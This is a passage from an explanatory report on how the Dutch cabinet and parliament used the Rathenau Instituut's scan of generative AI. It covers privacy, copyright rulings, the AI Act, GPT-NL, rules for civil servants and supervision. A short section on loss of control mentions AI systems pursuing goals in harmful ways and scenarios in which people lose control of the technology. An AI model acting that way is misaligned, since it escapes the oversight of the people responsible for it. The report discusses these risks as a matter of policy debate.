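The second of December was also the deadline for providers of older generative systems to start marking their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a voluntary code to help providers do this. Marking partly addresses the scan's concern about disinformation, because it can identify material from companies that follow the rules. However, the absence of a mark does not prove that an image is genuine.

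### Privacy, discrimination, secrecy and market power

The second course of action is mostly a list of questions about existing law. On data protection, the Rathenau Instituut points out that a chatbot can collect information about someone's mood, which generally lacks the extra protection that privacy law gives health data. It suggests considering extra protection for mood, speech, face and body data, and mentions a debate about "mental privacy" now that AI can process brain scans.

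The AI Act covers a small part of this. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. But the act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a face or voice. That definition excludes a chatbot that infers sadness from typed messages, although the scan raised concerns about this kind of intimate conversation.

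On discrimination, the scan asks what requirements the government will impose and what should happen if generative AI cannot meet them. The Digital Omnibus removes one practical barrier to testing for discrimination. Checking whether a system treats ethnic groups differently may require data on ethnicity, which privacy law normally protects. Developers and users of AI may now process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary, other data won't do, and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. However, the Omnibus does not set a standard for acceptable results, and it creates no duty to test systems outside the high-risk category.

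On security, the scan raises the question of how much insight and control politicians consider necessary when developers keep their models secret. The final act gives the Commission access to documentation that the public never sees. This helps supervisors more than independent researchers, whose lack of access the scan also identifies as a problem.

The Rathenau Instituut doubts whether competition law can limit companies that are strong in language models, search, social media and cloud computing at the same time. In 2023, the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the power of large platforms, covered generative AI only where it was part of a search engine. The institute also asks whether "fair markets" are a sufficient aim when schools and hospitals become dependent on these companies. The AI Act does little about this because it regulates product safety and does not address the concentration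 of ownership.

### Copyright

EU law lets developers copy publicly available works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has objected. The Rathenau Instituut saw several problems with this. Creators have to object themselves, they often cannot find out whether a developer used their work, and a trained model cannot easily "unlearn" it. The institute asked politicians to choose between AI-friendly copyright law and copyright law that protects creators.

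The AI Act modestly helped creators. A provider's copyright policy must respect their objections, and the public summary of training content gives them some idea of the sources. The summary does not list every work, so an illustrator may still be unable to tell whether a particular drawing was included.

German courts have since partly clarified how copyright applies to generative AI. In *Kneschke v LAION*, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled in September 2024 against a photographer who objected to the use of a picture in an AI training dataset, because the copying fell under the copyright exception for scientific research. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics, because its models had memorised them and could reproduce them in their answers.

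The rulings are compatible, because collecting works for analysis may be lawful even if storing recognisable copies in a model is not. The Munich ruling protects creators, but it does little for an artist whose style a model imitates without copying a particular work. Both rulings came from lower courts in one country, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the interpretation for all member states. A Hungarian court referred questions about Google's chatbot to the Court of Justice in 2025.

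### International agreements

The third course of action is based on the idea that Dutch or even European rules cannot reach every developer. The Rathenau Instituut hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which countries and companies elsewhere adopt EU rules, but thought it was too early to count on one. It repeated earlier advice that the Netherlands should practise "AI diplomacy". It also pointed to voluntary codes from the G7 and to rules on corporate responsibility that could cover the exploitation of data workers.

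The scan lists UNESCO's framework on AI ethics under binding agreements, although the framework is a recommendation that countries have no legal duty to follow.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the treaty mentioned in the scan, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The treaty is binding on countries that ratify it and requires them to make remedies available to people whose human rights an AI system has violated. This matches the hope expressed in the scan for better legal protection.

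But the scan expected the treaty to have an international effect only if it covered private companies, and the final text is weak on this point. It applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each country can either apply the treaty's obligations or take other suitable measures. The treaty therefore guarantees much less protection from commercial chatbots than from government algorithms.

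### Public investment and technological citizenship

The fourth course of action depends more on money than on law. The Rathenau Instituut recommends public funding for alternatives to the large companies' models, such as the Dutch language model GPT-NL, and compares this with CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. It wants governments to prefer open-source software when they buy AI, and to check how open it really is. It also calls for research into smaller languages, bias in large datasets, energy use and the inner workings of models, and for each sector to monitor what happens in practice, for instance in classrooms and hospital administration.

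CERN shows that countries can share a large scientific project. Unlike CERN, a public language model has to compete for customers. It also needs continual investment to remain useful.

The fifth course of action is about technological citizenship, by which the scan means that people know a technology's dangers, can deal with its risks and take part in democratic decisions about it. This begins with education about what generative AI can and cannot do. Schools, hospitals, libraries and artists' groups should then help start a wider debate, including about children's contact with chatbots. The institute compares generative AI with mobile phones, which became almost inescapable before people worried much about their effects.

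Because new policy takes time, the scan advises every organisation and user to ask under what conditions they want to use generative AI and whether they can use it responsibly now. It mentions UNESCO's call to keep the technology out of education for children under 13, and researchers who refuse to use it, but it doesn't recommend a general ban.

The advice is sensible for a hospital with lawyers and technical staff, but demanding for a teacher or a small business. The scan says that most companies offering these systems lack the expertise to judge their effects on human rights, and their customers usually know even less.

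European law has become less demanding on AI literacy. The AI Act originally required providers and organisations using AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the Digital Omnibus, they need only take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. The duty also covers only staff and others who work with AI on an organisation's behalf, so it doesn't help most of the citizens the scan's advice was meant for.

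## What did the government and parliament do with it?

Within six weeks, the Dutch cabinet had used the scan as one of the sources for its government-wide vision on generative AI, the *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI*. Three cabinet members sent the vision, which is about fifty pages long, to the House of Representatives on 18 January 2024. The scan also helped the cabinet settle several requests that the House had made in 2023.

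### A promise and four motions

The Dutch government's *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen*, a short list of those requests, accompanied the vision. Its first entry is a commitment, a minister's recorded promise to the House. In a committee debate on 22 March 2023, the state secretary at the Ministry of the Interior promised Van Weerdenburg, a PVV member, that a study of AI's impact on society would follow after the summer. The cabinet counted the scan and the vision together as that study. Both are narrower than the promise because they cover only generative AI, excluding, for example, software that scores people for fraud risk.

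The rest of the list consists of four motions, which are requests that a majority of the House has adopted:

- Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) and Rajkowski (VVD) wanted one coherent vision on the use, potential and risks of new AI products, including generative AI.
- The same two members wanted an inventory of AI's harmful effects on Dutch society. They also wanted the cabinet to ask organisations how they were reducing the risks before the AI Act applied, and to report back by the summer of 2023.
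- Dassen (Volt) wanted an analysis, ministry by ministry, of what the government's use of AI would mean for future jobs, policy-making and ways of working.
- Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz wanted the government to find out whether a Dutch advisory body could help it with AI developments that cannot wait for legislation.

The government claimed to have wholly or partly dealt with these motions, but it dealt with most of them only partly. The scan's chapter on risks matches the requested inventory of harms well. Dassen got much less of what he asked for, because the vision sorts the effects of generative AI by type of use and risk and does not analyse them for each ministry. On the advisory body, the government reported only that it was exploring the idea.

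The House may not have received a copy of the scan with these papers. The list describes the vision and the scan as part of what the government was presenting, but the covering letter, the Dutch government's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), has only two numbered annexes, the vision and the list. The scan may have been sent as a separate file. If not, members could follow the links in the vision's footnotes.

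More importantly, the government did not get everything it had asked for. In an annex to the vision, the Dutch government explains that it wanted an early assessment of generative AI's social impact, an evaluation of existing policy and a set of options. The Rathenau Instituut delivered the impact assessment and the options but left the full evaluation of policy to the cabinet. The cabinet therefore relied on its own overview of laws and programmes when it assessed its policy in January.

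### What the vision took from the scan

Thirteen of the vision's footnotes cite the scan. They support points about chatbots that infer a user's mood, the loss of skills, the political influence of technology companies, possible gaps in policy and the workload of supervisory authorities. The government had other sources for many of these ideas. It started work on the vision in May 2023 and held sessions with people from healthcare, education, the media and the police, among others.

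The Dutch government most clearly borrowed the scan's division of generative AI into roles, which it credits to the Rathenau Instituut. Its vision keeps the learning tool, the production tool and the problem solver, but drops the experience tool, the role of chatbots such as Replika. It mentions this subject only as a risk, that AI might replace intimate human contact, and gives little indication that many people seek out such chatbots on purpose.

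The roles then came up in parliament. The House's committee on digital affairs submitted written questions about the vision in February 2024, and the state secretary answered them on 27 June. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), the record of this exchange, GroenLinks-PvdA asks about generative AI as a "production tool" and D66 about AI as a "problem solver". The members probably took these words from the vision without thinking of the scan.

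In the reply to D66, the state secretary cited the scan for a list of potential benefits in education: less work for teachers, better teaching material, better results and more motivation. This was an odd use of a study that argued for restraint. The scan is also weak evidence for these benefits, because its chapter on benefits relied mainly on predictions.

The origin of the vision's four principles is less clear. The government wants generative AI to be safe, be just, serve human well-being and autonomy, and contribute to sustainability and prosperity. The first three closely resemble the scan's three groups of risks: safety, justice and human-centredness. It is plausible that the government borrowed them, since six officials from the ministry that led work on the vision attended the scan's workshop.

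However, the government links its principles to its own earlier digital agendas and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The scan discusses privacy and discrimination under safety, while the government puts both under justice and uses safety for misuse, accidents and large-scale disruption. Words such as "safe" and "just" are so common in AI policy that two groups of writers could easily choose them independently.

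The government's vision on generative AI misstated one of the scan's figures. The scan put cooling water use at half a litre per chat, but the vision gave it as "50 milligrams" and equated this with a bottle of water. Fifty milligrams is about one drop, or one ten-thousandth of half a litre.

The government was more careful about jobs. When the BBB asked what share of workers AI would affect, the state secretary cited the International Monetary Fund rather than the scan's figures. The fund estimates that AI will affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Slightly more than half of those jobs include tasks that people probably cannot or will not want to automate, so AI is more likely to support the worker.

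### Is existing policy good enough?

The cabinet was less worried about gaps in policy than the Rathenau Instituut was. In the covering letter, the cabinet judged its existing policy suitable "for a large part", pointing to programmes for research, education and responsible AI, and above all to the AI Act.

Timing explains some of the difference. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act two days after the scan came out, so the institute had to write without knowing whether the makers of general-purpose models would face separate duties. The cabinet could later point to those duties.

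The two positions are also closer than they sound. In the vision, the government accepts that existing policy may not cover every risk and says its own list of new actions will not be enough. In the covering letter, the cabinet cites the scan when it promises to keep monitoring whether policy and law are sufficient.

But monitoring is a weaker response than the evaluation the institute had recommended, because it can go on for years without reaching a verdict on which the House can hold a minister to account. The government also set no criteria when it promised to monitor, so it is unclear what would have counted as evidence that the law no longer sufficed.

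### Restraint or responsible experiments

The Rathenau Instituut argued for restraint because the systems make errors, their makers understand them only partly and new policy takes time. The government preferred "responsible experiments". It hoped for higher productivity and some relief from staff shortages, for instance in healthcare. It also argued that a government has to try the technology itself if it wants to steer it, because the risks and opportunities become visible only in concrete uses.

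In June 2024 the state secretary also addressed dependence on foreign companies, arguing that if Dutch organisations stopped buying foreign models, they would miss the newest technology, and the innovation that builds on those models would happen elsewhere. The state secretary said this could leave Europe with less control over its digital future.

A small trial with a risk assessment beforehand is a form of restraint, so the two sides could agree on much, but they differ on what should come first. In the Tweede Kamer's written exchange, GroenLinks-PvdA took a position close to the scan's and wanted to regulate the market behind the models and secure the public interest before making full use of the opportunities. The state secretary replied with information about government pilots and the public register of algorithms, but did not discuss the order. D66, by contrast, wanted the cabinet to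 encourage AI in healthcare more clearly.

The case for learning by doing is strongest for government pilots, where somebody records what went wrong. It is much weaker for everyday use in schools and companies. If a pupil never learns to write an essay, nobody will record that in a pilot report, and the damage may take years to become visible.

### Rules for civil servants

The cabinet was much stricter with its own staff than its talk of experiments suggests. At the end of 2023 it adopted a provisional position on the use of generative AI by central government organisations, which it summarises in the vision.

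The position set different rules for tools with and without a government contract. Freely available chatbots generally could not be shown to comply with privacy and copyright law. Civil servants were therefore not allowed to use them where this risked breaking the law, unless both the provider and the user could demonstrate compliance. Tools under contract had to meet the government's standard terms for IT purchases.

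Before using any application, an organisation also had to assess the risks to personal data and the effects of the algorithm, for example on human rights. It then had to submit the results of both assessments to its chief information officer and data protection officer for advice.

The government insisted that this was not a ban and only repeated existing law, but for a civil servant who wanted to use ChatGPT to shorten a memo, the effect was much the same as a ban. This approach is close to the scan's advice to ask first under what conditions one can use the technology responsibly. The scan probably did not cause it, because the cabinet based its argument on privacy and copyright law, and the state's own lawyers had advised on these tools in 2023.

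In June 2024, the state secretary promised a practical guide for all levels of government after the summer. Several ministries were writing their own guidelines in the meantime. A government-wide position followed in 2025.

### GPT-NL

The scan gave GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, as an example of a public alternative. The Ministry of Economic Affairs had promised 13.5 million euros for the model in November 2023, so the scan supported a decision the government had already made.

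Three non-profit organisations are building the model: the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which runs the national supercomputer. They want a transparent model that respects the ownership of data and makes users less dependent on commercial suppliers. In June 2024, the state secretary expected them to develop the model that year and the first applications to appear from 2025.

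GPT-NL's budget is about a seventh of the scan's estimate of the cost of training a model on the scale of the large companies' models. The government writes in its vision that "half a system" delivers much less than half the value, because users and investors move to the best one. By that reasoning, GPT-NL cannot compete with the leading chatbots on quality.

It can still be useful to researchers, who can study a model whose training data they know, and to a court or hospital, which may accept a weaker model if it can check where the data came from. The government also planned to support models for languages such as Frisian and Papiamento, which large companies have little commercial reason to serve well. This matches the scan's call for research into smaller languages. By June 2024 the Netherlands had also joined a European consortium for language technology, which is a more realistic route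 to the scale that the vision describes as essential.

### The rapid response team

The Rathenau Instituut was worried that the rapid response team might "intervene" as well as advise. In the vision, the government was now exploring something more modest, "an AI advisory body at the highest level (or Rapid Response Team AI)" that could advise the cabinet. This removes much of the scan's objection, since a body that only advises needs less democratic control than one that can act.

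In the written exchange, GroenLinks-PvdA returned to the question of control. It welcomed a centre of expertise but thought the debate about values and ethics belonged in the House, and the state secretary agreed. Officials were still working out the body's powers and checking what the law on government advisory bodies allowed. It was also undecided whether the body would advise the cabinet or the government more broadly.

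The VVD wanted the new body's opinion on a ban on disruptive recommendation algorithms, which the House had called for in a motion that the cabinet declined to carry out. The state secretary replied that this might be possible, depending on the role the body was given. NSC asked why the plan was still in the exploratory phase, and the state secretary referred it to the answers to the VVD, which contained no date. By then, eight months had passed since the House asked for advice on urgent developments.

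### Money and powers for supervisory authorities

In its vision, the Dutch government repeats the scan's concern about supervisory authorities almost unchanged. It cites the institute twice on this point and promises to keep evaluating whether the authorities have enough knowledge, staff and money.

The VVD then asked whether the Dutch data protection authority had the capacity to enforce privacy law properly. Without saying yes or no, the state secretary answered that the authority received recurring extra funding and had a budget of about 41 million euros in 2024, and that the question would come up in talks with the authority. The budget covers all of the authority's work, so it is a poor measure of its capacity for AI.

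Coordination between the authorities, another problem the scan had identified, improved more. An algorithm in a hospital can fall under both the data protection authority and the health inspectorate. The authorities can agree which of them acts, and they can align their interpretation of the rules in a joint chamber for algorithms and AI. In January 2023, well before the scan, the data protection authority had also set up a directorate to coordinate the supervision of algorithms.

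D66 asked how an authority can find out what data a company used to train a closed model. The state secretary replied that the data protection authority can demand information, enter premises and inspect data, and that the AI Act requires a public summary of the training content. These powers help if the company keeps good records and cooperates, but they don't give the authority a way to check the company's answers against the model itself.

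### Loss of control and the news

The scan did not take sides in the dispute over human extinction from AI, but the government and some members of parliament went further. The government's vision mentions AI that helps someone make a virus and systems that pursue goals in harmful ways. The government also calls for international agreement on auditing the most advanced models before their release.

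NSC wanted more done. It described scenarios in which people lose control of the technology, and asked for an international AI strategy and measures to limit the damage from future incidents. The state secretary pointed to the AI Act, the United Nations and the international AI safety summits, where large companies had promised access to new models before release. Some had since given AI safety institutes that access. Audits of this kind resemble the scan's idea of a permit, but companies can refuse them.

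NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of Dutch news companies, also criticised the vision, which it thought paid too little attention to the effects on news. The BBB asked whether the automated copying of websites threatened independent journalism. The state secretary's answer dealt almost entirely with copyright and left it to publishers to organise themselves and enforce their rights in the civil courts. Enforcing copyright does not address the broader risk described in the scan, that personalised news could leave citizens without shared facts.

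### Public dialogues

The government took up the scan's call for public debate in its action plan. The vision lists dialogue sessions by the Rathenau Instituut in 2024 as a new action, with the Ministry of the Interior responsible. The government also wanted to expand the AI Parade, a series of public meetings run by a coalition of companies, researchers and public bodies, and to consider appointing someone to coordinate such initiatives.

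D66 wanted to know what the cabinet itself thought about AI in healthcare. The government encourages its use there, warns that replacing human contact may be undesirable, and then concludes that society needs a debate. A dialogue can inform a decision about chatbots in nursing homes, but someone still has to make it, and the vision does not explain how the results of the sessions would reach a minister or the House.

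The government's vision also uses the scan's term "technological citizenship", but more narrowly. The term appears in a passage about giving everyone the means and skills to benefit from generative AI. The scan's definition includes taking part in democratic decisions about the technology, which could mean deciding against it.

The institute says that members of the House were enthusiastic about its scans. The written exchange offers little evidence for or against this, because the questions were about the vision, not the scans.

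### Left to the next cabinet

The cabinet that wrote the vision had already fallen, which limited what it could promise. It had funding for the actions under way and some of the new ones, but not for the ideas it was still exploring, including the advisory body. It left the decisions on those ideas to its successor.

The Dutch government promised the House a progress report at the end of 2024 that would consider whether new measures were needed. The state secretary repeated the promise in answers on 27 June 2024 and added that the report would describe several of the government's pilots. A new cabinet took office on 2 July and inherited the promise and the unfunded plans.
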